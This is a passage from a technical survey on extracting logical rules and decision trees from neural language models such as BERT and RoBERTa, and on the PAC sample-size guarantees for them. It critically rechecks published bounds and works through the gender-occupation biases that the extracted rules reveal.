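With 200 equivalence queries, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models. One was "nurse ∧ male → ⊥". The other four had the same form, with "female" and either priest, mathematician, footballer or banker. The sentence doesn't mention gender, so "banker ∧ female → ⊥" means the model never chooses "she" for a banker, whatever the period and location.

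Other rules were more specific:

| Rule | Model | Runs (of 10) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer ∧ female → Australia | BERT-large | 10 | "she" for a lawyer only in Australia |
| diplomat ∧ female → Oceania | RoBERTa-large | 10 | "she" for a diplomat only in Oceania |
| dancer ∧ male ∧ Europe → ⊥ | BERT-base | 7 | never "he" for a European dancer |
| singer ∧ female ∧ 1951–1970 → ⊥ | RoBERTa-base | 8 | never "she" for a singer born in this period |
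| singer ∧ male ∧ 1951–1970 → ⊥ | RoBERTa-large | 8 | never "he" for a singer born in this period |

The last two rules show that the two RoBERTa models make opposite choices for the same singers. For BERT-large, the rules "fashion designer ∧ male → Americas" and "fashion designer ∧ male → before 1875" each appeared in eight runs. Together they imply that the model chooses "he" for a fashion designer in at most one of the 60 combinations of period and location, including those with unknown values.

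Blum and colleagues compared the rules with *template probing*, the standard way to measure such biases. They filled the template with the details of real people from Wikidata and averaged the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" for each occupation. All the stereotypes in the extracted rules matched the probing results. However, they had used those results to pick ten clearly biased occupations out of 60, which weakens this evidence. Extraction also shows how features interact. *Investigating Biases in Rules Extracted from Language Models*, a Bergen master's thesis on the same approach, likewise reports similar biases but more complex relationships between attributes. In their presentation slides, Blum and colleagues say that the search takes longer because there are more combinations to consider.

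Probing results are also known to depend on the wording of the template, and even a change of tense can alter them. Rule extraction with one fixed template has the same weakness, because it targets the model's behaviour on that wording.

### Whether these rules have a guarantee

Blum and colleagues write that their approach gives probabilistic guarantees that the rules are correct and exhaustive, "provided it is given sufficiently large sample batches". Ana Ozaki, a co-author of that paper, later wrote with colleagues that the 2023 results had no PAC guarantee, but that running the algorithm without a limit on simulated equivalence queries could have provided one.

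The limit on equivalence queries is a problem only when a run reaches it, because the run then returns a hypothesis that has never passed a test. Larger batches of examples don't change that. Otherwise, for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 83 fresh examples per test are enough when the limit is 200 queries, 77 when it is 100, and 70 when it is 50.

The running times suggest that many runs reached the query limit. For BERT-base, runs took an average of 72 minutes with a limit of 50 queries, 194 minutes with a limit of 100 and 723 minutes with a limit of 200. If most runs had passed a test before their hundredth query, raising the limit from 100 to 200 would have changed the average little. Ozaki and colleagues are therefore probably right about most runs with limits of 50 and 100. The times don't show whether most runs with a limit of 200 reached it. Removing the limit would still not have been enough,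 because a poor hypothesis can pass a test that uses a very small batch, and nobody can calculate an ε for the published rules without knowing the batch size.

Blum and colleagues instead judged reliability by repetition, treating rules that appeared in at least seven of ten runs as the most relevant. But repetition can't replace a test of the rule itself. With 100 equivalence queries, "singer ∧ male → before 1875" appeared in seven of the ten runs on RoBERTa-large. With 200, it was no longer among the frequent rules, and the much weaker rule about singers born between 1951 and 1970 had taken its place. This suggests that further counterexamples had refuted the stronger rule.

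"Exhaustiveness" also promises too much, because sampled tests can miss rules that matter only on rare inputs.

Even a passed test wouldn't directly cover the rules in the tables above, because it applies to the full hypothesis, which includes the clauses for exceptions. The published rules are only the Horn part. The two differ only on the listed exceptions, all of which the network rejects, so

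error of the Horn part ≤ error of the full hypothesis + probability of the listed exceptions.

In the example with four features, listing both d and the empty input as exceptions makes the full hypothesis exact, but the Horn rule a → ⊥ still has an error of 12.5% under the uniform distribution. The analyst has the list of exceptions and can add up their probabilities. The BERT experiments have 6 · 10 · 11 · 3 = 1,980 possible inputs, because each kind of feature can be missing. If these inputs are equally likely, 100 exceptions could raise the error by up to about five percentage points.

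With so few inputs, the analyst doesn't need a probabilistic guarantee. Gender doesn't appear in the sentence, so the 1,980 inputs produce only 660 different sentences. The analyst can run a model once on each sentence, store the answers, and use them to answer every membership and equivalence query exactly. The stored answers also cover intersections, because the intersection of two inputs with at most one feature of each kind also has at most one feature of each kind. The 106,000 comparisons calculated above would mostly repeat inputs the analyst had already checked. The experiments show that the method can find readable rules in language models, but they don't test it on the kind of problem where sampling is better than checking every input.

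### Asking larger language models for ontologies

Chatbots allow more direct membership queries, since the learner can ask in words whether a general statement is true. Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi (2024), in *Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs*, tried this with GPT-3.5, Mistral, Mixtral and two versions of Llama 2, all now several generations old. Using five small ontologies about subjects such as animals and football, they asked the models whether statements of the form "every A is a B" were true.

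Testing only true statements made the models look more accurate than they were. The smaller Llama 2 model labelled 64 of the 67 statements in the ontologies true. When the researchers tested every pair of concept names, it again labelled nearly all the correct statements true, but only about a fifth of the statements it labelled true were correct. On the animal ontology, the accuracy of the five models ranged from 51% to 89%. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, because they compare the models with the ontologies. Measuring the fidelity of what the learner extracted required no sampling, because the learner had queried every pair.

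The models were also inconsistent. The researchers tested each model on 106 statements, including those that follow logically from others. In 11 of the 530 answers, a model did not classify a statement as true even though it followed from statements the model had classified as true. No ontology can match such a model exactly, just as no Horn formula matches a network with non-Horn examples. The researchers suggest counting everything that follows from the "true" answers as true, which replaces the model's answers with a logically consistent approximation. About 29 answers, some of which may be among the 11, were neither clearly "true" nor clearly "false".

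Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, also simulated equivalence queries, using a sample of statements labelled true or false. Such a sample can support a guarantee under the usual conditions for random tests. A chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time, so the analyst also has to fix the settings or store the first answer. Otherwise, there is no definite target to measure error against. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?* (2025) looks for bias in language models with a different family of methods, which fit rules to a set of data points through a simpler surrogate model such as a decision tree.

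In *PAC Learning of Concept Inclusions for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, Obiedkov and Sertkaya (2025) adapt the Horn algorithm to ontologies and replace its equivalence queries with random statements. They state the usual PAC guarantee, with error measured as the probability that the learned ontology and the target disagree about whether a random statement follows. They mention a language model as one possible teacher, but in their experiments a reasoning program used a known ontology to answer the queries.

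Their results depended heavily on the distribution from which the algorithm drew statements. They used each learned ontology to find the members of categories in a database of 112,320 individuals. Without an ontology, a search found 10% of the correct answers. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the version of their algorithm that learns only true statements raised this to 69% when it drew statements uniformly and to 98% when it drew statements that matched the individuals in the database. Both guarantees had the same ε and δ, but the uniform one mostly covered statements that searches of this database would not need.

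The second distribution changes during the run, because the learner uses what it has learned to choose which statements to draw. If each test uses the current distribution, Angluin's proof still works, since both the hypothesis and the distribution are fixed before the draws begin. The bound then applies to the distribution used in the last test.

If the teacher is a language model, inconsistent answers could keep the run from ending, but the bound would still hold for a hypothesis that passed its test. Da Silva and Yovine also stated ε and δ for their runs on bracket transformers, but brackets are a far narrower target than a chatbot's answers about animals.

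## 2024–2025: decision trees with a stated sample size

No one could calculate ε for the Horn rules extracted from BERT and RoBERTa in 2023. Ozaki and colleagues later studied the same four models with TREPAC, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree using a number of labelled examples fixed in advance. TREPAC draws one random sample and fits a tree to it, without equivalence queries. Its guarantee relies on the sample being large enough for every tree it might have chosen. The required sample size therefore depends on the size of the hypothesis class, unlike in Angluin's approach, which tests each hypothesis on fresh examples.

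### How TREPAC grows a tree

The analyst chooses ε, δ, the maximum number n of questions in the tree, and the number k of training errors to tolerate. A training error is a sampled input on which the tree and the network disagree. A formula converts these choices into a sample size m, and TREPAC then proceeds as follows.

1. Draw m inputs from D and label them with the network.
2. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf, and put that leaf in a queue.
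3. Take the next leaf from the queue and replace it with the question that best separates the two labels.
4. Put each of the two new leaves in the queue if the tree is wrong on more than k/(n + 1) of the sampled inputs that reach it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tree has at most k training errors, the tree has n questions, or the queue is empty.

A tree with n questions has n + 1 leaves. If no leaf exceeds the threshold in step 4, the total is at most k.

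TREPAC measures how well a question separates the labels by *binary entropy*. If a share q of the inputs in a group has the label "she", the entropy is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). With logarithms to base 2, this is 0 for a group with only one label and 1 for an even split. In the running example, the network fills in "she" in 54 of 360 sentences, so the entropy is 0.61 before any question. Asking about nurses leaves one group that is all "she" and another with nine "she" sentences out of 315, which lowers the average entropy to 0.16. Asking whether the person was born after 1970 lowers the average only to 0.60, so TREPAC would ask about nurses first.

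The choice of k affects when TREPAC stops. The tree "nurse → she, everyone else → he" is wrong on 2.5% of sentences. For n = 3 and k = 5, TREPAC draws 187 examples, and this tree makes at most five errors on them in about two out of three runs. In those runs, TREPAC stops without adding a question about dancers, although a tree with three questions would match the network exactly.

### What the trees looked like

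For the 360 pronoun sentences, Ozaki and colleagues set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, allowed trees of 3, 6, 10 or 18 questions, and tolerated 0, 5, 10 or 15 training errors. They extracted a tree from each model for each of the 16 combinations, and repeated every extraction ten times.

The tree sizes come from a theorem in Kearns and Mansour's *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms* (1996). By this theorem, an algorithm that builds a tree from the root down can reach any desired accuracy by growing the tree large enough, if some available question always predicts the label at least slightly better than chance. The theorem contains an unspecified constant c, and the sizes 3, 6, 10 and 18 come from setting c to 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1. The theorem doesn't specify these values, so it doesn't guarantee that trees of these sizes can match the models.

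In practice, the average training error was below 20% for every model and setting, and with 18 questions the trees fitted the whole sample. Because there are only 360 sentences, Ozaki and colleagues could also run each model on all of them and calculate the exact error of every tree. These are the averages for n = 10 and k = 10, where each run drew 367 examples.

| Model | Training errors among 367 examples | Sentences the tree gets wrong, of 360 | Error |
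|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 6.6 | 16.2 | 4.5% |
| BERT-large | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 8.8 | 15.9 | 4.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 5.0 | 9.8 | 2.7% |

All four errors are far below the permitted 20%, but this is a mild test of the guarantee. The 367 draws with repetition typically include about 230 different sentences, so each tree was trained on nearly two thirds of the inputs used to measure its error. The 20% bound is also easy to meet here, since the rule "always he" in the running example has an error of only 15%.

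For RoBERTa-base, the mean number of training errors was 8.8, with a standard deviation of 3.0. Ten runs are unlikely to vary that much if none has more than ten errors, so some trees probably reached ten questions while still making more than ten training errors, and the stated guarantee doesn't cover those trees.

Ozaki and colleagues found higher training errors for the RoBERTa models than for the BERT models, and suggested that models trained on more text may be more complex and need larger trees. The exact errors give this little support, because BERT-base has the highest error of the four models.

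The trees split mostly on occupation, and less on birth period and location. The most frequent rule was "nurse → female", with a frequency of 0.50. Other rules gave "he" for an industrialist (0.18), a footballer (0.16) and a boxer (0.12), and "she" for a fashion designer (0.02) and a dancer (0.02).

The frequencies add up to one, so they are apparently shares of all the rules counted, not the share of trees that contain each rule. They agree with the occupational biases that Blum and colleagues found with Horn rules. A frequency measures how often TREPAC produced a rule, not the rule's fidelity to the network.

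### How many examples k errors cost

The finite-class bound (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) would apply if TREPAC accepted only trees that fit every example. Because TREPAC tolerates errors, it is more likely to accept a bad tree and so needs a larger sample. The argument behind the bound, with one change, gives a correct sample size.

Consider a single tree whose error p is above ε. The number of training errors it makes on m independent draws follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The probability of at most k errors is

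B(m, k, p) = the sum over j = 0, 1, …, k of C(m, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(m − j).

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m draws are the errors. The sum gets smaller as p increases, so for any bad tree it is at most B(m, k, ε). Adding up this probability over all the bad trees in H gives at most |H| · B(m, k, ε). The guarantee therefore holds if

|H| · B(m, k, ε) ≤ δ.

There is no simple formula for the smallest m that satisfies this, but a computer can find it quickly by trying successive values. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends exact binomial calculations of this kind over the usual approximations, which can be misleading when errors are rare.

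Ozaki and colleagues instead derived a formula:

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|(k + 1)/(δ · ε^k)) + k.

Their proof starts from the binomial sum above but drops the coefficients C(m, j). With 479 examples and 15 errors, the coefficient is about 10^28. The last line of the proof contains another mistake, which has the opposite effect. The preceding inequality requires ε^k in the numerator of the fraction, but the formula has it in the denominator. For ε = 0.2 and k = 15, that multiplies the fraction by 5^30, or about 10^21. The two mistakes partly cancel, so we can't tell from them alone whether the resulting sample sizes are too small.

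Each cell of the table gives the sample size from the formula, then the size required by the exact binomial condition, for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. Both use n^22, the number of trees that Ozaki and colleagues assumed.

| Questions in the tree | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 132 / 119 | 187 / 184 | 235 / 234 | 282 / 279 |
| 6 | 209 / 187 | 263 / 260 | 311 / 315 | 358 / 365 |
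| 10 | 265 / 238 | 319 / 314 | 367 / 373 | 414 / 426 |
| 18 | 329 / 296 | 384 / 376 | 432 / 439 | 479 / 494 |

For k = 0, the formula is the finite-class bound. It gives 13 to 33 more examples than necessary because it replaces 1 − ε with the slightly larger e^(−ε). This surplus disappears as k grows. In six of the 16 cases, all with at least six questions and at least ten permitted errors, the formula gives too few examples, by at most 15.

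### A class for which the formula fails

The theorem behind the formula covers every finite hypothesis class, so a single class that violates the bound refutes the theorem. This example uses the values from the last cell of the table, which are ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1, k = 15 and a class of 18^22 (about 4.1 · 10^27) hypotheses. Suppose each input is a list of 18^22 − 1 bits, and each bit is independently 1 with probability just above 0.2. Hypothesis i outputs the i-th bit, and the one remaining hypothesis is the target, which always outputs 0. Every hypothesis except the target then has an error just above ε, so they are all bad.

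The formula gives 479 examples. The probability that one particular bad hypothesis makes at most 15 errors on them is

B(479, 15, 0.2) ≈ 4.0 · 10^−28.

This is tiny, but there are so many bad hypotheses that on average about 1.65 of them pass. Because the bits are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 1 − e^(−1.65), or 81%, whereas the theorem guarantees at most 10%.

Langford used such a construction to show that a bound based on the exact binomial tail can hardly be improved for classes in general. Decision trees are a much more favourable case because many of them give the same answers on most inputs. They therefore tend to pass or fail together, which makes the chance that at least one bad tree passes smaller than the sum. The 81% failure rate shows only that the formula can't be trusted for an arbitrary class, and it doesn't apply to TREPAC's trees.

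### Counting the trees

All the sample sizes in the table depend on |H|, the number of possible trees. Ozaki and colleagues took it to be n^22 for trees with n questions about 22 features. They don't derive this number, which appears to be 22^n with the base and exponent swapped. There are 22^n ways to assign a feature to each of n questions.

Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Risk analysis for tree predictors*, counts trees directly by multiplying three numbers:

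- the number of shapes that a tree with n questions can have, which is the n-th Catalan number (5 for n = 3)
- the number of ways to choose a feature for each question, which is 22^n
- the number of ways to label the n + 1 leaves, which is 2^(n + 1).

For three questions, this gives 5 · 22³ · 2⁴ = 851,840 trees.

| Questions in the tree | n^22 | Direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 · 10^10 | 851,840 |
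| 6 | 1.3 · 10^17 | 1.9 · 10^12 |
| 10 | 1.0 · 10^22 | 9.1 · 10^20 |
| 18 | 4.1 · 10^27 | 3.6 · 10^38 |

Up to ten questions, n^22 is larger than the direct count, so using it is wasteful but safe. From 11 questions on it is smaller, and at 18 it is too small by a factor of nearly 10^11. With the direct count, the exact condition gives these sample sizes:

| Questions in the tree | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
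|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 | 129 | 173 | 213 |
| 6 | 138 | 204 | 256 | 303 |
| 10 | 227 | 303 | 361 | 413 |
| 18 | 409 | 495 | 563 | 623 |

All the published sample sizes for trees of up to ten questions are large enough. For n = 10 and k = 15, the formula gives 414 examples, one more than the 413 required. For trees of 18 questions, every published sample size is too small, by 80 to 144 examples.

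"Too small" here means only that this argument doesn't establish the guarantee; the trees may still be good. The direct count treats two trees as different even if they give the same answer on every sentence, so a more careful count might bring the numbers down. But a proof needs an upper bound on the number of different functions the trees can compute. The direct count is such a bound, and nobody has shown that n^22 is one for 18 questions.

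The direct count also gives a better idea of how many more examples a larger tree needs. Each additional question multiplies the number of trees by up to 176, which adds about 23 examples at ε = 0.2. Under n^22, each additional question adds fewer examples as the tree grows, and going from 17 to 18 questions would add only about six.

Cesa-Bianchi describes a way for an analyst to choose the number of questions in a tree after seeing the data. Every tree receives a weight, the weights add up to at most one, and a tree's share of δ is proportional to its weight. For example, trees with n questions could share δ/(n(n + 1)) among them, the same division that Angluin's tests can use for successive equivalence queries. A tree with ten questions and no training errors then needs 248 examples, instead of 227 when the size is fixed in advance.

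### More examples than sentences

There are only 360 sentences, but five of the 16 published sample sizes are larger than that, or six with the direct count. In these cases, as in the Horn experiments, running the model once on every sentence would take less computation.

Running the model took up almost all of the extraction time. Labelling 367 sentences took between 86 and 509 seconds on a laptop, depending on the model, while growing a tree took about a thousandth of a second. At the speeds Ozaki and colleagues recorded for their largest samples, labelling all 360 sentences would take less than five minutes for any of the four models. They labelled every sentence to check the guarantee. Sampling therefore wasn't needed in this setting, though the experiment does show that trees with few training errors can describe these models.

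Sampling becomes worthwhile when there are more features. If the template had five slots with 20 options each, instead of three slots with five, nine and eight, it would produce 3.2 million sentences and have 100 features. By the direct count, a tree with ten questions and no training errors would then need 295 examples at ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, only 68 more than with 22 features. The required sample size depends on the logarithm of the number of features, not on the number of possible inputs.

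### When no tree fits the network

Ozaki and colleagues keep the assumption of realizability, that H contains a perfect tree, but the bound doesn't need it, because the probability that a bad tree makes at most k errors is the same either way. Angluin's tests don't need the assumption either. Langford proves the corresponding bound without mentioning a target, and allows the labels to be random.

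Realizability affects whether TREPAC finds a tree it can certify. If H contains a perfect tree, some tree makes no training errors, but TREPAC may miss it because it chooses one question at a time and never revises a choice. If the best tree in H has an error of 5%, it will make about 18 errors on 367 examples, so TREPAC usually won't meet a limit of k = 10. It then stops at n questions with more than k errors, and its theorem doesn't cover the resulting tree.

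The analyst can still obtain a bound in that case. Langford's version holds for all classifiers and all numbers of training errors at once, so the analyst doesn't need to fix k beforehand. The analyst counts the errors e that the finished tree makes and finds the largest p for which B(m, e, p) is at least δ/|H|. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tree's error is at most p. For a tree with ten questions that makes nine errors on 367 examples, roughly the average for RoBERTa-base, this gives p = 19.1%. The exact error of those trees averaged 4.4%. Most of the difference arises because the same data is used to choose among 9 · 10^20 trees and to measure the chosen tree's error. If an analyst tested a finished tree on 367 new examples and found 16 disagreements, about the number expected from an error of 4.4%, the bound would be about 6%.

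To plan a sample when no tree is expected to fit perfectly, it helps to think of the permitted errors as a share q of the sample. Langford gives an approximation, the relative-entropy Chernoff bound, according to which

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/K, with K = q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)),

is enough. The quantity K measures how surprising an error rate of q would be if the true rate were ε, and it shrinks towards zero as q approaches ε. For trees of ten questions with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the sample grows as follows.

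| Permitted share of training errors | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 227 |
| 5% | 539 |
| 10% | 1,379 |
| 15% | 6,036 |

Certifying a tree takes many more samples when its error is only slightly below the allowed limit ε. An analyst who expects an error of about 15% is therefore better off choosing ε = 0.3 than ε = 0.2.

### A small error that falls on one rule

The bound covers the tree as a whole, but people read a tree rule by rule. Someone interested in nurses wants to know whether "nurse → she" is right, and they can't determine that from a bound that allows up to 20% error over all 360 sentences. That is 72 sentences, and only 45 are about nurses, so a tree could be wrong on every nurse sentence and 27 others and still be within the bound. In the running example, the tree that answers "she" only for dancers born after 1970 is wrong on all the nurse sentences and nothing else.

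In general, if a rule applies with probability w under D and the whole tree has an error of at most ε, the error among inputs the rule covers can be as high as ε/w, capped at 100%. To limit the error among nurses to 20% in this way, the whole tree would need ε = 0.2 · 0.125 = 0.025. With ten questions and no training errors, that takes 1,998 examples instead of 227.

TREPAC would be very unlikely to output that particular tree. The tree would make about 46 errors on 367 examples, and the chance of it making ten or fewer is about 2.5 in 100 billion. But the guarantee has to cover all 9 · 10^20 trees at once, and multiplying that chance by the number of trees gives a bound far above one. The exact errors of the trees in the experiment are known only because every sentence was labelled. The least faithful trees, those for BERT-base, were wrong on 16.2 sentences on average, so even if all of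 these concerned nurses, the trees would on average be right about at least 28 of the 45.

The remedy is to draw inputs that satisfy a rule's conditions and test the rule on those. Suppose a finished tree has r rules, one for each leaf. For each rule, the analyst draws inputs from D restricted to those the rule covers, and accepts the rule if the network agrees with it on all of them. To keep the total risk at δ, each rule gets a share of δ/r. Each then needs

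m ≥ ln(r/δ)/(−ln(1 − ε))

examples, or slightly fewer than (1/ε) ln(r/δ). With δ = 0.1, this comes to:

| Questions | Rules r | Per rule, ε = 0.2 | Total, ε = 0.2 | Per rule, ε = 0.05 | Total, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 17 | 68 | 72 | 288 |
| 6 | 7 | 20 | 140 | 83 | 581 |
| 10 | 11 | 22 | 242 | 92 | 1,012 |
| 18 | 19 | 24 | 456 | 103 | 1,957 |

These examples are in addition to those used to grow the tree, because the rules must be fixed before the test. The number of possible trees then no longer matters. At ε = 0.2, the totals are close to the number of examples that the whole-tree bound requires when k = 0, but they support a stronger statement. If every rule has an error of at most ε, so does the whole tree, even if some rules start to apply more often. For example, the share of sentences about nurses could rise from 12.5% to 50% without affecting the bound, as long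 as the mix of birth periods and locations among nurses stayed the same.

A rule with a few exceptions can fail this test even though its error is well within ε. In the running example, "not a nurse → he" is wrong on nine of 315 sentences (2.9%), so it would pass a test with 22 examples only about 53% of the time. The binomial calculation shows that with 31 examples per rule, the analyst can accept one disagreement and keep the same guarantee for 11 rules at ε = 0.2. This rule would then pass about 78% of the time.

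Restricted sampling is easy when the analyst generates the inputs. For "nurse → she" under the uniform distribution, the analyst fixes the occupation and draws the birth period and location at random. Restricted sampling is harder when the inputs come from a stream of real data. If a rule covers one input in 360, the analyst has to search about 7,900 inputs to find 22 that it covers, although the network needs to label only those 22. When a rule covers few inputs in total, checking them all is simpler. In a tree with 11 rules, ruling out an error above 5% for nurses by sampling would take 92 draws, but there are only 45 sentences about nurses.

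Ozaki and colleagues describe a promising extension in which TREPAC would sample at the leaves while the tree is still growing, as Trepan does. They expect the analysis to be complex because drawing inputs that satisfy a leaf's conditions changes the distribution. Angluin's argument for repeated tests handles at least a simple version of this extension. When TREPAC creates a leaf, the conditions and the label are already fixed, so checking the leaf on a fresh sample of the inputs that reach it is an ordinary test of one hypothesis. A tree with n questions has 2n + 1 nodes, each of which was a leaf when it was created, so each test can have a failure probability of δ/(2n + 1). For ten questions, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, that requires 24 examples per node and at most 504 in total. A leaf that passes needs no further question. If the tree reaches ten questions before every leaf has passed, the guarantee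 covers only the leaves that have, and the analyst knows which rules those are.

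## 2019–2026: checking a finished rule set by sampling or by proof

TREPAC's guarantee depends on how many trees the algorithm could have chosen. An analyst can instead check a finished rule set directly, whichever algorithm or person wrote it and even if the rules have known exceptions. The analyst can compare the rules with the network on fresh random inputs or prove from the network's weights that they hold.

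### Measuring agreement when the rules have exceptions

Suppose the rules disagree with the network on a share p̂ of n inputs drawn from D. Their true error p may be higher, because a sample can contain unusually few disagreements by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample understates the error by γ or more:

Pr[p̂ ≤ p − γ] ≤ e^(−2nγ²).

To see why, let Xᵢ be 1 if the rules and the network disagree on the i-th draw and 0 if they agree, and let S be the sum of p − Xᵢ over the n draws. The sample understates the error by at least γ exactly when S ≥ nγ.

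1. For any s > 0, S ≥ nγ means the same as e^(sS) ≥ e^(snγ). A quantity that is never negative and has average A reaches a value t with probability at most A/t. The chance is therefore at most the average of e^(sS), divided by e^(snγ).
2. Because the draws are independent, the average of e^(sS) is a product of n equal factors, one for each draw. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(s²/8), whatever p is.
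3. The chance is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snγ). This is smallest at s = 4γ, where it equals e^(−2nγ²).

Setting the bound equal to δ gives the number of fresh examples:

n = ln(1/δ)/(2γ²), rounded up.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true agreement is then no more than γ below the measured agreement. For γ = δ = 0.05, this guarantee requires 600 examples. As with Angluin's tests, it does not depend on the size of H or on realizability, as long as the rules are fixed before the analyst draws the examples.

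If the rules and the network agree on every example, 59 examples are enough to certify an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. But the nurse hypothesis from the running example, whose error is 0.025, passes that test only about 22% of the time. It is more likely to pass a test that allows some disagreements, but such a test needs more examples to certify the same error. Each test in the table gives the same guarantee.

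| Test | Draws | Disagreements allowed | Chance that the nurse hypothesis passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disagreements | 59 | 0 | 22% |
| Hoeffding with γ = 0.02 | 3,745 | 112 (3%) | 97% |
| Exact binomial calculation | 600 | 20 | 92% |

Hoeffding's inequality requires many samples here because it has to hold for every error rate p, including rates near 50%, where samples vary most. The binomial calculation needs fewer because it uses the low error. The gap between the first two tests also widens as the required precision increases, because one sample size grows with 1/ε and the other with 1/γ². When ε and γ are both 0.001, the sample sizes are 2,995 and about 1.5 million.

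The estimate also works for any learner stopped early by a time limit, including L*. If the last hypothesis disagrees with the network on 66 of 600 fresh examples, its measured agreement is 89%, and its true agreement is at least 84% with 95% confidence.

If the analyst may resume the learner after a disappointing result and test again, the analyst has to divide δ among the tests, as in Angluin's algorithm. Allowing for ten tests raises the size of each sample from 600 to 1,060.

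### Fresh examples and reused ones

Runs cut short are a problem in practice. *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Neider and Ghosh, 2020) presents pacX, a tool that describes a classifier with logical formulas. A program synthesizer searches for a formula that fits every counterexample found so far. pacX tests that formula on fresh samples from any fixed distribution D, following Angluin's schedule.

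They first tried pacX on a small decision tree that uses two of 16 features to classify animals as fish or not. pacX recovered the rule "has fins and does not breathe" in 0.42 seconds. They then ran it on neural networks trained on three standard datasets, asking for formulas that describe the network near a particular input. One result was "(milk and no feathers) or (backbone, no fins and cat-sized)". Every run on a network reached the 300-second limit, so none of these formulas had a guarantee.

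| Dataset | Average number of conditions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.2 | 69% |
| Iris | 7.3 | 85% |
| Zoo | 6.5 | 89% |

The synthesizer took at least 96% of the time, and testing took the rest. At the speed of these runs, testing another 600 inputs would have taken less than a minute and given each formula a certified level of agreement, although that level would have been low for some formulas.

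pacX can also discard a formula that is good enough. The synthesizer has to fit every counterexample, including a very rare one. If the user's grammar allows only finitely many different formulas, pacX is certain to stop, but it may do so by reporting that no formula fits, even though an earlier one had an error below ε. Hoeffding's estimate could have certified that earlier formula.

pacX's guarantee is weak for a small region, as TREPAC's is for a single rule. pacX counts only the disagreements inside the region but measures their probability over all of D. If the region has a probability below 5%, every formula meets the bound for ε = 0.05, however wrong it is there. Drawing inputs only from the region again fixes this.

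In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (2025, revised 2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues design the test to allow some disagreements. Their *register automata* read sequences of numbers, such as share prices, and can store a few of them for later comparison. An automaton with one register can check whether a sequence keeps rising by storing the latest number and comparing it with the next. An ordinary finite automaton would first have to sort the numbers into a few fixed ranges.

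A learner proposes an automaton, and each round of testing draws 600 fresh sequences from a reference distribution D. The automaton may disagree with the network on at most 30 of them. It must also be stable, so for each sequence on which it agrees with the network, an exact algorithm looks for a nearby sequence that changes the automaton's answer. If the network's answer changes too, the run ends because the network is unstable there. If only the automaton's answer changes, the learner receives the nearby sequence as a correction.

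Hong and colleagues ran this on 19 tasks, using a recurrent network and a transformer for each task and five definitions of "nearby". Of the 190 runs, 38 ended with an accepted automaton, 142 showed that the network was unstable, and ten were undecided after ten rounds. Each accepted automaton agreed with its network on at least 95.2% of the test sequences, and the median agreement was 99.6%. The low number of acceptances is therefore mostly due to unstable networks rather than to a limit on how well automata can match them.

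By Hoeffding's inequality, an automaton that passes one round agrees with the network on at least 90% of D, with 95% confidence. But a run can have ten rounds, and adding up their 5% risks leaves only 50% confidence. Hong and colleagues point out that giving each round a smaller share of the risk solves this. The exact binomial calculation shows that the 600 examples already support a stronger claim. An automaton with 90% agreement would pass a round only about six times in a million, and even over ten rounds, the agreement is at least 92% with 95% confidence.

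In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) draw a single sample from D and reuse it for every tree they consider. To show users the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity, they look for several trees instead of one. A tree is *Pareto-optimal* if no other tree is better on one of these measures and at least as good on the other. Their simplicity score favours trees with fewer questions and, among trees of equal size, those with questions the user has marked as easy to understand.

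Their tool, ALPO, spends half its time on a heuristic search for good trees. It then passes each tree to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. The solver looks for a tree that is better by at most ten correct examples and five simplicity points. If there is none, the original tree is *locally* Pareto-optimal.

Joshi and colleagues tested ALPO on small networks with four hidden layers of seven neurons each, and on a decision module for a taxiing aircraft. An older tool, Synplicate, finds every Pareto-optimal tree if it finishes, but on two of the four main benchmarks it found none in 20 minutes. ALPO found at least four trees for each of those two and verified that two of them were locally optimal.

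Reusing the sample weakens the guarantee. The sample has to be large enough for every tree in the class, so its size again depends on ln |H|. Joshi and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.25 and δ = 0.1 without assuming that any tree fits the network exactly, which implies samples of about 435 to 590 examples. For the aircraft module, the solver improved one tree's measured agreement from 0.916 to 0.918, a difference of about one example in 435. The improved tree is optimal on the sample, but its true agreement could be as low as 0.67, and the original may well be better under D. If the finished tree were tested on 435 fresh examples with the same result, the guaranteed agreement would be about 0.87.

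### Answering the equivalence query with a proof

Sampling can always miss inputs on which the rules and the network disagree. For *binarized* networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output takes one of two values, a SAT solver can rule out such disagreements. A binarized neuron works like the m-of-n questions in Trepan's trees. For example, it might switch on when at least two of these three conditions hold: input 1 is on, input 2 is off, input 3 is on. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues used this two-valued structure to write a binarized network as a logical formula, the first exact encoding of this kind for a deep network.

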